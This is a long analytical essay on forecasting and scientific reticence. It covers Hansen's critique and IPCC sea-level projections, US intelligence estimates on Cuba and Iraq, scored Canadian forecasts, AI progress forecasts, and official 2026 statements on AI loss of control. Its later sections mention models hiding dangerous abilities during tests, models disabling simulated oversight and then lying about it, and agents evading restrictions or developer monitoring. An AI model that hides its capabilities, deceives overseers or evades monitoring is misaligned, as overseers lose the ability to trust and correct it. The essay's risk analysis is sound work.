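The scientific part of the argument was that ice sheets can break up much faster than they grow. Melting snow leaves a darker, wetter surface, which absorbs more sunlight and melts further. Much of the meltwater runs down to the base of the ice and helps it slide towards the sea. Warmer seawater also thins the floating ice shelves that hold back glaciers on land. When the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica collapsed, the glaciers behind it flowed faster.

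Hansen thought measurements showed that this had begun. The area of Greenland that melts in summer had grown from about 450,000 square kilometres in 1979 to more than 600,000 in 2002. Satellite measurements of gravity showed Greenland and Antarctica each losing about 150 cubic kilometres of ice a year, at least twice as much as several years earlier. The distant past was worrying too, because three million years ago, when the world was only 2–3°C warmer than today, the sea was about 25 metres higher, give or take 10.

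Hansen gave an example in which the ice sheets add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and this amount doubles every decade. Their total contribution would reach about 5 metres by 2095, but only 15 cm of that would come by 2045, and three-quarters would come in the last twenty years. Hansen admitted that he couldn't prove the ten-year doubling time. If it was roughly right, though, anyone who waited for sea level measurements to settle the question would find out much too late, which is the same evidence dilemma that arises with AI.

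Hansen named several causes of reticence. Scientists are trained to be sceptical, and journals more readily accept papers that claim little and add many caveats. A scientist who raises a false alarm suffers for it soon, whereas the harm from keeping quiet comes later. When the glaciologist John Mercer warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disintegrate, Hansen noticed that the scientists who called this alarmist seemed to gain authority. Funding may also encourage caution. Hansen believed that cautious scientists won more of it, and the US Department of Energy had reversed a decision to fund his own group after the group published a paper on global warming in 1981.

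Most of Hansen's evidence is personal experience, and he conceded that he could not see how to prove that reticence existed. His best evidence comes from a 1989 conference, where one participant told a journalist that most people there would say in a secret ballot that greenhouse warming was probably under way. Another participant was bothered that a scientist was "telling Congress things that we are reluctant to say ourselves".

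Other evidence is weaker. In *Scientific Reticence*, Hansen (2017) reports that a leading science journalist decided not to cover one of his papers on rapid sea-level rise because five of the six experts consulted advised against it. Those five may have been reticent or may have thought the paper was wrong. Funding could also encourage scientists to overstate risk as well as understate it. S. I. Rasool, a critic of the 1981 paper, suggested that some scientists emphasised the worst case to get funders' attention.

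Hansen's 2007 article made "reticence" a common complaint about the IPCC, but it did not ask the IPCC to change. "Reticence is fine for the IPCC," he wrote, because its care helps to make its conclusions authoritative. He wanted a separate panel of leading scientists to hear the evidence and promptly issue a report in plain language. His best suggestion was a study by the US National Academy of Sciences.

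### The missing ice

Earlier in 2007 the IPCC had projected that the sea would rise 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. According to Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues in *Climate change prediction* (2013), the IPCC had at least four ways to deal with the ice sheets. It could, for example, have used the existing ice-sheet models and explained their faults, made rough estimates by several simpler methods and published them all, or described its range as a probable minimum.

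Instead they added up what they could calculate reasonably well, such as the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of mountain glaciers. They assumed ice would keep flowing into the sea at about the recent rate, and said they had left out any rapid change in that flow. Richard Alley, a lead author, explained that "we don't know enough to give an answer".

That was honest, but the range still misled people. The upper figure in the previous report had been 88 cm, so journalists wrote that the IPCC had reduced its projection, just when many glaciologists were becoming more worried. The 2001 report had left out rapid ice loss from West Antarctica because scientists generally thought a major contribution this century was very unlikely. The 2007 report left it out because the IPCC didn't know how large it would be, and a reader who saw only the range couldn't tell that the reason had changed.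 The IPCC could have called the range a probable minimum without doing any new research.

*Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (Garner, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) collected projections from 74 studies and compared them with the IPCC's. The table takes the range for each IPCC report up to 2013 from that paper. The last row combines the lowest and highest scenarios in the 2021 edition of the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*.

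| IPCC report | Rise by about 2100 | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 31–110 cm | Extremes across all emissions scenarios |
| 1996 | 13–94 cm | Extremes across all scenarios |
| 2001 | 9–88 cm | Extremes across all scenarios |
| **2007** | **18–59 cm** | **5–95% ranges across scenarios, without rapid changes in ice flow** |
| 2013 | 26–82 cm | "Likely" ranges across scenarios |
| 2021 | 28–101 cm | "Likely" ranges across scenarios |

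The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf, writing on the climate science blog RealClimate (2021), describes the IPCC as "having to correct itself upward again and again". This has been true since 2007, but the upper figure fell in each of the three updates before that. The comparison is rough because the definitions changed. Still, consistent understatement doesn't explain these figures very well, because the first report has the highest number in the table.

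Garner and colleagues found that most upper estimates of sea-level rise in individual studies of high emissions exceeded the IPCC's. They suspect that large groups of authors drift towards conservative conclusions, but they also give more innocent explanations. The IPCC often reports a narrower range of possible outcomes than other researchers do, and the models it trusts most may underestimate how much ice sheets respond to warming. The comparison shows that the IPCC's headline ranges left out the high end of the research. It can't show whether those higher estimates are correct, because they are projections for 2100.

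In 2021 the IPCC handled the gap differently. It gave a likely rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100 under very high emissions, with medium confidence, but added that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, or 5 metres by 2150, "cannot be ruled out", with low confidence, because scientists understand the ice sheets poorly. It also plotted this case on its main sea-level graph. It relied partly on structured expert judgment to estimate what the models could not. A US government assessment had included scenarios of 2 and 2.5 metres four years earlier.

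This is much better than a caveat because it gives a coastal planner a number and explains that the missing processes could make the rise much larger. But the IPCC calls the larger rise a "low-likelihood, high-impact" case, and a footnote defines the probability of such outcomes as "low or not well known". A minister who skips the footnote will assume that the scientists consider a 2-metre rise improbable, when they may only have been unable to estimate its probability.

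### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues wanted to know whether the sea-level projections were part of a pattern. They gathered earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with observations and interviewed scientists who studied the ozone layer and West Antarctica.

Several of the comparisons showed underestimates. The IPCC's 2001 report had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Summer sea ice in the Arctic shrank much faster than the models had predicted. No IPCC projection had included the carbon that thawing permafrost could release. Other comparisons were more mixed. Warming was in the upper part of the range projected in 2001 but below what the 1990 report had projected. On hurricanes, the IPCC had been slightly more forceful than a later group of experts.

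Brysse and colleagues concluded that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", perhaps more in large assessments than in their own work. They propose that scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, and therefore demand more evidence for an alarming claim than for a reassuring one. A general fear of mistakes wouldn't explain this, because a scientist can be wrong in either direction. Attacks from political opponents also make scientists more cautious about alarming claims. As evidence that politics isn't the whole explanation, they cite geologists and palaeontologists who resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic.

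One of their main cases is about scientists who did speak early. In February 1992 NASA researchers warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. Their chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and an unnamed spokesman said it would issue no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell". Research on false alarms mostly asks whether the public stops listening. In this case the people who gave the warning became less willing to give another, which may be just as harmful. (In 2011 an Arctic hole did open, comparable to those seen over Antarctica in some years.)

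The study has limits, several of which Brysse and colleagues admit. Their cases are a small share of all climate projections, and each underestimate could have causes other than caution. Two of the main comparisons used much of the same data, so they are weaker evidence than two independent results would be. Some comparisons cover only about fifteen years, a period in which natural variation matters a good deal. One of the four authors, Michael Oppenheimer, had already criticised the IPCC's 2007 decision on ice. The study can't show that this decision produced too low a figure, because the projection runs to the end of the century.

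In the interviews, Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists often privately expected a worse future climate than the best guesses they put in IPCC reports. That would be more serious than leaving out what they couldn't model. But this is one scientist's impression of other people's private views, and the best way to test it is to check whether the published best guesses turned out too low.

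### How past projections turned out

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with observations, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

A projection can fail because modellers misunderstood the climate or guessed wrongly about future emissions, which physicists have no special ability to predict. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared how much each model warmed for a given amount of extra heat trapped by greenhouse gases and other human influences. On this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations, two warmed too much and one warmed too little. The researchers found no evidence of systematic error in either direction.

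Three of the 17 came from the IPCC reports of 1990, 1996 and 2001, and all three passed both tests. This fits poorly with the least-drama hypothesis, under which the bias should be strongest in large assessments. Scientists also predicted warming accurately in the 1970s, when it was a fairly dramatic prediction.

Hansen's own record is mixed. One of his 1981 projections scored best of all 17, but the 1988 scenario he considered most plausible overestimated warming by about 54%. Hausfather and colleagues attribute this largely to methane and some industrial gases increasing more slowly than Hansen had assumed. Hansen attributes it to a model that was too sensitive.

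These results are reassuring about average temperature, which is among the best-measured quantities in climate science. They don't test the treatment of extremes. A projection also counts as consistent if its difference from observations falls within the uncertainty, so a small bias could go unnoticed.

In 2025 two researchers at Tulane University and their colleagues checked the sea-level projections in the IPCC's 1996 report against thirty years of satellite data. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports that the IPCC had projected a rise of almost 8 cm and that the sea rose 9 cm. But the IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm. Its total was only a little over 1 cm too low, so it must have overestimated the other contributions by about 1 cm combined. The projection was accurate partly because these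 errors offset each other, and that may not happen again if ice loss accelerates.

It is too early to say whether the 2007 range was wrong. RealClimate gives the rate of rise between 2006 and 2018 as 3.7 mm a year, which would add up to 37 cm in a century, near the middle of the range. But the rate has doubled in thirty years, and if it keeps increasing, the rise could well exceed 59 cm. The outcome depends largely on the ice sheets, which the range left out.

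### The most likely outcome and the worst plausible one

Simon Sharpe, a former British government official, and the climate scientist Rowan Sutton have both argued that predicting the future differs from assessing a risk. A scientist making a prediction asks what is most likely to happen, while someone assessing a risk starts with the outcome to avoid and asks how likely it is and how soon it could come. A panel can therefore make very good predictions and still neglect to assess the risk.

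Suppose scientists tell two coastal cities to expect the sea to rise by 80 cm. Each city could spend $1 billion on a higher sea wall, which would prevent $20 billion of damage if the sea rose by more than 1.5 metres. By the cost-loss rule, a city should build the wall if the chance of such a rise is above 5%. If the chance is 1% in the first city and 10% in the second, only the second should build. Neither city can decide from the best estimate alone, because it is the same for both.

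A likely range doesn't help much either, because it typically leaves out the highest 17% of outcomes, and the cities' 5% threshold falls within that 17%. Rahmstorf compares this to living near a new nuclear plant. Few people would be satisfied to hear that it was "likely" to work well, say with 83% certainty, if nobody mentioned a few percent chance that it would blow up.

The distinction between prediction and risk assessment resolves much of the apparent conflict in the evidence. Hausfather and colleagues tested predictions and found them good. Hansen, Rahmstorf, and Garner and colleagues mostly criticised risk assessment, and an accurate central estimate does not answer that criticism. Until 2021, they had a strong case on sea level.

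On balance, the record shows omission of poorly modelled processes rather than a general bias towards good news. Omission can still cause an underestimate, even when every author is willing to report bad news. If an assessment leaves out a process that could speed up ice loss, its total will be too low if that process turns out to matter. The main complication is the Arctic, where models underestimated a decline that was already under way rather than a remote extreme. But that was also a failure to model ice, so it fits the same explanation.

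Scientists' dislike of drama may still have influenced how they handled what they didn't know. The 2007 authors had four options and chose one that produced a modest number. But a rule that every number must rest on a trusted method would have led them to the same choice, and the evidence can't separate the two explanations. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because a bolder author working under the same rule would have left out the same ice.

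### What carries over to AI

An AI panel could easily repeat the mistake of 2007. Its members can add up what researchers have measured, such as test scores and reported incidents, and readers may take the result for the whole risk. How a model behaves when it does not detect monitoring is much harder to measure and could be left out of the total. The panel can use the same safeguard, which is to say what it left out and whether including it would probably make the risk look larger or smaller.

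The direction of the error is harder to predict for AI than for sea level. Faster ice flow could only raise the sea, so omitting it could only make projections too low. The risk from AI could be higher or lower than current evidence suggests, because models may hide dangerous abilities during tests but may also do worse in ordinary workplaces than on benchmarks. A panel that omits these possibilities has not necessarily understated the danger.

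The gap left by scientific caution is probably wider for AI than for climate. The IPCC omitted the extremes of a quantity whose central estimate was fairly good. Loss of control has no good central estimate, and the poorly understood part may be most of the subject. Hansen could support his fears with satellite data and evidence of ancient sea levels. An AI panel would find its worst case harder to defend, because no earlier society is known to have built highly capable AI.

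The social pressures that Hansen described do not fully apply to AI. His glaciologists worried in private, whereas several prominent AI scientists, including Bengio, have warned in public. Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN's AI panel gives catastrophic risk too much space. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that AI experts are secretly more worried than their reports suggest. But a group can still be more cautious than its members, and this is easier to check in AI than it was in climate science because anyone can compare what panel members say under their own names with what they sign together.

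AI panels could also use the method Hausfather and colleagues used to separate errors about physics from errors about emissions. If a panel estimates how likely a harm is under a stated assumption, such as that companies keep their present safeguards, later readers can tell whether the panel misjudged the technology or what companies would do.

The IPCC's timetable is the feature of its approach least suited to AI risk assessment. Fourteen years passed between the report that left out rapid ice flow and the one that gave a figure of nearly 2 metres for it. The sea rose about 5 cm in that time, so coastal cities could still use the figure when it was published. At the rate METR measured in 2025, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete would double 24 times in fourteen years. No trend is likely to last that long, but even a two-year delay would span three doublings.

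## How accurate intelligence estimates and AI forecasts have been

Intelligence analysts are supposed to answer questions like the one the IPCC left open in 2007, where the evidence is too thin for a calculation but somebody has to act. Their answers are useful only if they are reasonably accurate. The two best-known American failures were opposite errors. In 1962 analysts missed nuclear missiles that were already arriving in Cuba, and in 2002 they warned of Iraqi weapons that did not exist.

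### Cuba, 1962

By September 1962, Soviet ships were bringing weapons to Cuba much faster than before, and US intelligence agencies had to explain why. In an estimate from earlier that year, quoted by the Hoover Institution, they had wrongly judged that the Soviet bloc was unlikely to station combat units of any kind on the island.

In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) explains how his office reached the conclusions of 19 September. The analysts had no direct evidence of nuclear missiles, so they reasoned from Soviet motives. They thought Soviet leaders wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion and knew that an offensive base might provoke one. The analysts accepted that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage. But Soviet leaders had been careful in earlier crises, and the analysts thought even a submarine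 base was more likely than a missile base.

In *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, Keeley (2022) dates the first credible report of the missiles to 21 September, two days after the agencies approved the estimate. The CIA's inspector general later found eight reports that pointed to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of them should have made people stop and think, but that even those would only have softened the estimate's judgment. In the State Department's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*, dated 18 October, analysts counted at least eight launchers and sixteen missiles in western Cuba.

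Kent explained that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He argued that his office had correctly predicted how angry the Americans would be and that Khrushchev had not. He had a point, since Khrushchev had to withdraw the missiles, but the president needed to know what Khrushchev would do, even if it was a mistake. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, observes that the analysts assumed Khrushchev understood American opinion about as well as they did, and apparently never tested that assumption. Khrushchev had calculated that the United States would not dare to act once the missiles were working.

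Kent also defended the decision to commit to an answer. He wrote that an estimate saying the Soviets might do this or might do that does not help a planner, and that one that always predicts the worst will either bore its readers or frighten them into a bad decision. Surprisingly, he did not discuss the option of giving odds, though he published his essay on words and probabilities in the same year. The estimate he was defending called missiles "incompatible with Soviet practice" without giving a probability.

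A figure of 10% might have changed what the Americans did, even though it would have been no better as a prediction of Khrushchev's behaviour. Their spy planes had mostly avoided the interior of western Cuba since early September, partly because officials feared that the new anti-aircraft missiles would shoot one down. Under the cost-loss rule, a 10% chance of nuclear missiles so close to Florida would probably have justified an earlier flight.

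### Iraq, 2002

The Iraq estimate came out of a debate about going to war. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's inquiry, senators asked for it in September 2002, and the agencies had never written a national estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The US Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments* (2002) stated flatly that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons, and added that it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The agencies had high confidence in the first judgment and moderate confidence in the second.

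Inspectors searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion and found no stockpiles of biological weapons, no substantial stocks of chemical weapons and no attempt to restart the nuclear programme after 1991. The WMD Commission (2005), appointed by President George W. Bush, said US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The agencies were right that some of Iraq's missiles could fly further than the UN allowed.

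The WMD Commission's *Case Study* criticises analysts because their suspicion of Saddam Hussein "hardened into a presumption". It does not blame them for the suspicion itself, since he had used chemical weapons and hidden whole programmes from inspectors. Once the presumption had formed, almost no evidence could have changed their minds. Most agencies thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for enriching uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996, but analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story.

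An earlier mistake made this one more likely. In November 1990 the agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer to one than almost anyone had thought. They reacted by lowering their standard of proof, and for the next decade they were reluctant to take a lack of evidence as good news.

The dissents were more accurate than the main text. The Department of Energy, which had experts on uranium centrifuges, said the tubes were probably not for the nuclear programme, although it agreed that the programme had restarted. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was building drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents. The State Department's analysts found the evidence for a restarted nuclear programme inadequate and were "unwilling to speculate" about when Iraq might get a bomb. But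 no agency dissented in the key judgments from the mistaken claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

The State Department's position looks a lot like scientific reticence. Its analysts declined to give a date because the evidence could not support one, and they were closer to the truth than the colleagues who gave one. In 1962, however, the best judgment came from McCone, the intelligence director, who had suspected on very little evidence that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. A rule against drawing conclusions from weak evidence would have helped in the first case but hurt in 1962.

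The public got a worse version of the Iraq estimate. A week before Congress voted on the use of force, the CIA released a public paper based on the estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found striking differences between the two. The public paper mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes but did not name their departments.

Congress reorganised the intelligence agencies in 2004. Thomas Fingar's *From Mandate to Results* attributes the law to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the war in Iraq. According to ODNI, the law required someone to be responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence was objective and free of political considerations. Fingar, who had led the State Department bureau that dissented in 2002, took charge of analysis. Estimates then began to include dissents more routinely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Office Gives Dissenters Their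 Due*. Officials issued standards for analysts in 2007 and revised them in 2015 and 2023.

These reforms are sensible, but it is hard to say whether they made estimates more accurate. They set rules for how analysts worked and did not require anyone to count how often the estimates were right.

### Why famous failures are a poor sample

Well-known intelligence failures are a biased sample for judging how accurate analysts are. If perfectly calibrated analysts give each of 1,000 possible attacks a 5% chance, about 50 will happen. Historians will write books about some of those 50 and ignore the other 950, so their readers may conclude that the analysts were always wrong. Secrecy adds to the bias, since a government can hardly hide a surprise attack but often keeps quiet about one it prevented.

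*Assessing estimative accuracy* similarly criticizes judging US intelligence by a handful of failures, and adds that readers who want a more balanced picture have "essentially nowhere to turn". The failures still deserve attention, because they are famous for the damage they did. An agency that is right about 94 elections and wrong about six wars has a poor record despite being 94% accurate, because the wars matter more.

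Kent's office once tried to work out how often its estimates were right. *How Good Is Your Batting Average* (Marchio, 2016) describes nearly 150 "validity studies" that the agencies wrote between 1955 and 1962, covering more than 200 estimates. Most of the studies concluded that the main judgments had been sound. But the agencies were judging their own estimates, with no numbers and apparently no common criteria. One study called an estimate on Algeria incorrect because it had given a settlement within a year a somewhat better than even chance, and none came. An event with a 55% chance fails to happen 45% of the time, so we can learn very little about the analysts from this one miss.

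The most useful of the studies covered more than 80 estimates on the Soviet Union. Its author, Kent's deputy Abbot Smith, found three serious errors, including a failure to foresee the 1956 uprisings in Eastern Europe. In 1958, he attributed the worst mistakes to "resistance to the idea that change and development would occur". Recognizing this bias was evidently not enough to prevent it, since four years later his own office decided that missiles in Cuba would be out of character for Moscow.

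The programme petered out in about 1962, to Kent's relief. Smith later estimated that a full tally would mean checking some 25,000 judgments, many of them conditional or vague. In *On the accuracy* he asked how far off a number had to be before it counted as an error. Most people would call a prediction of 500 Soviet missiles a success if there turned out to be 510, but there was no agreed cutoff.

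War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that after the Iraq estimate, Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of central intelligence, examined the history of US intelligence agencies and found that they had called events correctly about three times in four. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the calls were, since a forecaster in a desert can be right 99% of the time by always predicting no rain.

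Some analysts object to scoring altogether. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, has recorded one objection, that analysts who wait to be confident will warn too late, so an earlier warning is worth more even if it is less accurate. This is a good argument against counting only hits and misses. It is much weaker if analysts give probabilities, because an analyst who gives a danger a 10% chance is penalized very little if it doesn't happen.

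### 1,514 Canadian forecasts

The best systematic evidence comes from Canada, where one group of analysts wrote down probabilities. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines reports on the Middle East and Africa that 15 analysts in a government intelligence unit wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The internal drafts had a probability beside each forecast, on a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10, but the finished reports left these numbers out. One analyst, for example, gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months.

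Two experts from outside the division checked whether the forecast events had happened. The researchers excluded forecasts that were too vague to check or to express as a numerical probability, which left 1,514. In 94% of these, the analysts had put the probability on the correct side of 50%.

Mandel and Barnes also used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The Canadians averaged 0.074. Someone who always forecast the overall rate at which events happened would have scored 0.240.

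The analysts were also well calibrated but underconfident, meaning their probabilities were too close to 50%. On average, their probabilities were about 13 percentage points away from perfect calibration. They were more underconfident about difficult questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts follow a norm of caution because they must defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and officials. Intelligence analysts can therefore be reticent too, even when they give numbers.

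Intelligence analysts who move every estimate towards 50% make likely dangers look less likely and unlikely ones look more likely. The scientific reticence that Hansen described has a different effect, because scientists who leave out a poorly understood danger leave readers unaware of it. For rare catastrophes, underconfident estimates are therefore probably safer than omissions.

Mandel and Barnes showed that a simple correction could remove most of the error. It moved forecasts of 75% up to 90% and 25% down to 10%, and cut the average gap from about 13 points to under 5. But it also moved 10% down to zero, which could be disastrous, because a minister would never hear about an attack that the analyst had given a 1 in 10 chance. The researchers warn other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts.

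These results are impressive, but the analysts mostly chose their own questions, some of which may have been easy. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tested whether easy questions explained the results. It used 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely", which the researchers converted into numbers. The forecasts were again well calibrated but underconfident, and those among the reports' most prominent judgments were as good as the rest. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* examined ten unclassified products, including the key judgments of two US national estimates, and also found reasonable calibration.

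The results of studies of verbal forecasts depend on how someone translates the words into probabilities. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) describes a method in which analysts read a forecast and say what probability it implies. They may have to do this even for a statement that the agency "cannot rule out" an attack.

On the whole, the evidence suggests that analysts forecast ordinary political events well, at least over about a year. Mandel and Barnes think regularly scoring forecasts would help agencies avoid swinging between too many false alarms and too many missed warnings, as American agencies did on Iraq between 1990 and 2002.

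### Forecasts of AI progress

AI forecasters have been much more willing than most officials to give numbers, and some of their forecasts can now be checked against events. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel asks the same questions of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who are the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. The superforecasters' skill appears to be real. In a two-year tournament reported in *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Tetlock, 2015), 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events, and the better forecasters stayed surprisingly consistent.

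That skill did not carry over well to AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, also scored his own forecasts.

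| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics** | Todd | **32% by end of 2026** | **94% by September 2026** |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
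| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, but did not expect AI to reach 97% until 2030. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of extremely fast progress, underestimated AI revenue. Its largest AI company had annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual figure was about $65 billion. But on other measures, progress was only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

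The six misses in the table are closer to one large mistake than to separate ones. Progress sped up in 2024, and anyone who expected it to slow down again would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue at once. Eighteen months is also a short time, and a few years of slower progress could still prove the superforecasters right.

Forecasts of AI's effects on the economy have been more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Harm usually depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do, so forecasters who greatly underestimated how fast test scores would rise did not necessarily underestimate harm.

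Forecasters who stated their numbers plainly still underestimated AI, but they could see the error and work out its cause. Todd attributes his early underestimates to two mistakes. He often split the difference between the old trend and the faster one, and he misjudged how test scores grow. An advance similar to one that doubles a score from 2% to 4% takes a score of 10% to 20%, but he had expected about 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

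If Todd had written in 2025 only that AI "may" do much better at mathematics, he could not have checked his forecast and corrected it. Kent's office had that problem with its validity studies, and any AI panel that avoids figures will have it too. Forecasters who use figures can still overcorrect. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. A forecaster who has underestimated progress for two years might now be tempted to believe any projection of rapid growth, much as analysts after 1991 were too ready to believe claims about Iraq.

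### Forecasts that nobody has scored

Mandel and Barnes had to leave out many of the statements that a minister would most want to check. About 15% of the judgments in the Canadian reports were conditional, of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely". Of the unconditional forecasts, about 16% used words like "could" or "might" and so had no numerical probability, and about a fifth of those with a probability had no clear outcome. When the researchers counted the vague forecasts as 50%, the average score was still good, but this does not show whether the warnings among them were useful.

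Conditional forecasts are also a gap in AI forecasting. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to conditional ones. Governments mostly need conditional forecasts, such as how much a safety rule would reduce the chance of an accident. If a government adopts the rule, nobody finds out what would have happened without it.

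Forecasts of rare catastrophes are the hardest to score. On the panel of 40, four members gave a 20% chance of serious damage from an escaped AI system within three years, and the other 36 gave 1%. Suppose a minister initially considers the two groups equally likely to be right. If three years pass without such damage, the minister should become only slightly more confident in the majority, moving from 50% to about 55%, because even the four worried members gave an 80% chance that nothing would happen. If the damage does occur, the minister will learn that the four were probably right, but too late to act on their warning.

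An analyst who rounds every 1% danger down to zero worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0001 per forecast. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the Canadian analysts' excellent average score of 0.074 about whether they would have noticed a 1% chance of disaster.

In a tournament on existential risks that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave much lower odds of an AI catastrophe than AI experts did. The superforecasters also underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. This should count against their low odds to the extent that they relied on slow progress, but they may have had other reasons, such as expecting governments to intervene.

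The two groups could learn more by finding questions they disagree on that will have answers within a year. For example, the 4 worried panellists and the other 36 presumably disagree about whether a model will get past its developer's monitoring in the next round of tests. The result would give the minister some reason to trust one group more than the other while there was still time to act, though it would not prove that anyone's estimate of 20% or 1% was correct.

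## What official bodies have said about AI risk

Official bodies have published a good deal about AI risk since 2025. Some of these publications include probabilities, but hardly any are for the harms that worry governments most. Loss of control is the best subject for comparing the bodies' wording, because two scientific bodies wrote about it three times in 2026 and Yoshua Bengio helped lead both. The last text in the table is a press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026).

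| Date in 2026 | Body | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| February | Bengio and colleagues | "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks" |
| July | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly" |
| September | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | "no assurance that humans can reliably keep AI agents under control today" |

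A minister who read only these sentences would think the danger had gone from absent to present in seven months. Some of that change was real, since AI agents improved and one serious incident happened in between. But the two bodies also defined the danger differently. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The UN panel's September definition covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

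An agent that evades its restrictions for a weekend before engineers shut it down would not meet the first definition but might well meet the second. The February and September sentences could therefore both be true of the same system at the same time. A loose definition makes false alarms more likely, and forecasters cannot usefully compare their odds if they are predicting different events.

### Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report

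Bengio and colleagues discuss loss of control for eight pages without giving a probability. They write that some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" because the harm could be so severe. The second group could include people with very different estimates, since under the cost-loss rule a catastrophe merits attention whether its probability is 1% or 60%.

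The previous edition described three groups of experts, according to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. Some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some saw a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserved attention because of its severity. The 2026 wording has only two groups, so readers can no longer tell that some experts consider loss of control likely.

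Bengio and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to three conditions that would all have to hold. AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and an environment that gave them the opportunity. Because the probabilities multiply, an expert who gives each condition a 50% chance, assuming the others hold, arrives at 12.5%, while one who gives each a 10% chance arrives at 0.1%. Fairly mild disagreement about each condition can therefore produce estimates more than a hundredfold apart. Bengio and colleagues helpfully discuss the evidence for each condition separately, but give no odds for any of them.

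In February they judged that the first condition did not yet hold and that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, although the relevant abilities were improving. Researchers had seen models disable simulated oversight and then make false statements about it, but only in laboratory settings, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Agents still lost track of long tasks.

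They came closest to a warning when they wrote that managing the risk could require substantial preparation in advance, despite the uncertainty. This means governments may have to decide before anyone knows how likely the harm is. The warning would have been better if they had said roughly how long the preparation would take, since governments need to be warned much earlier if it takes ten years than if it takes six months.

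### Forecasts and scenarios to 2030

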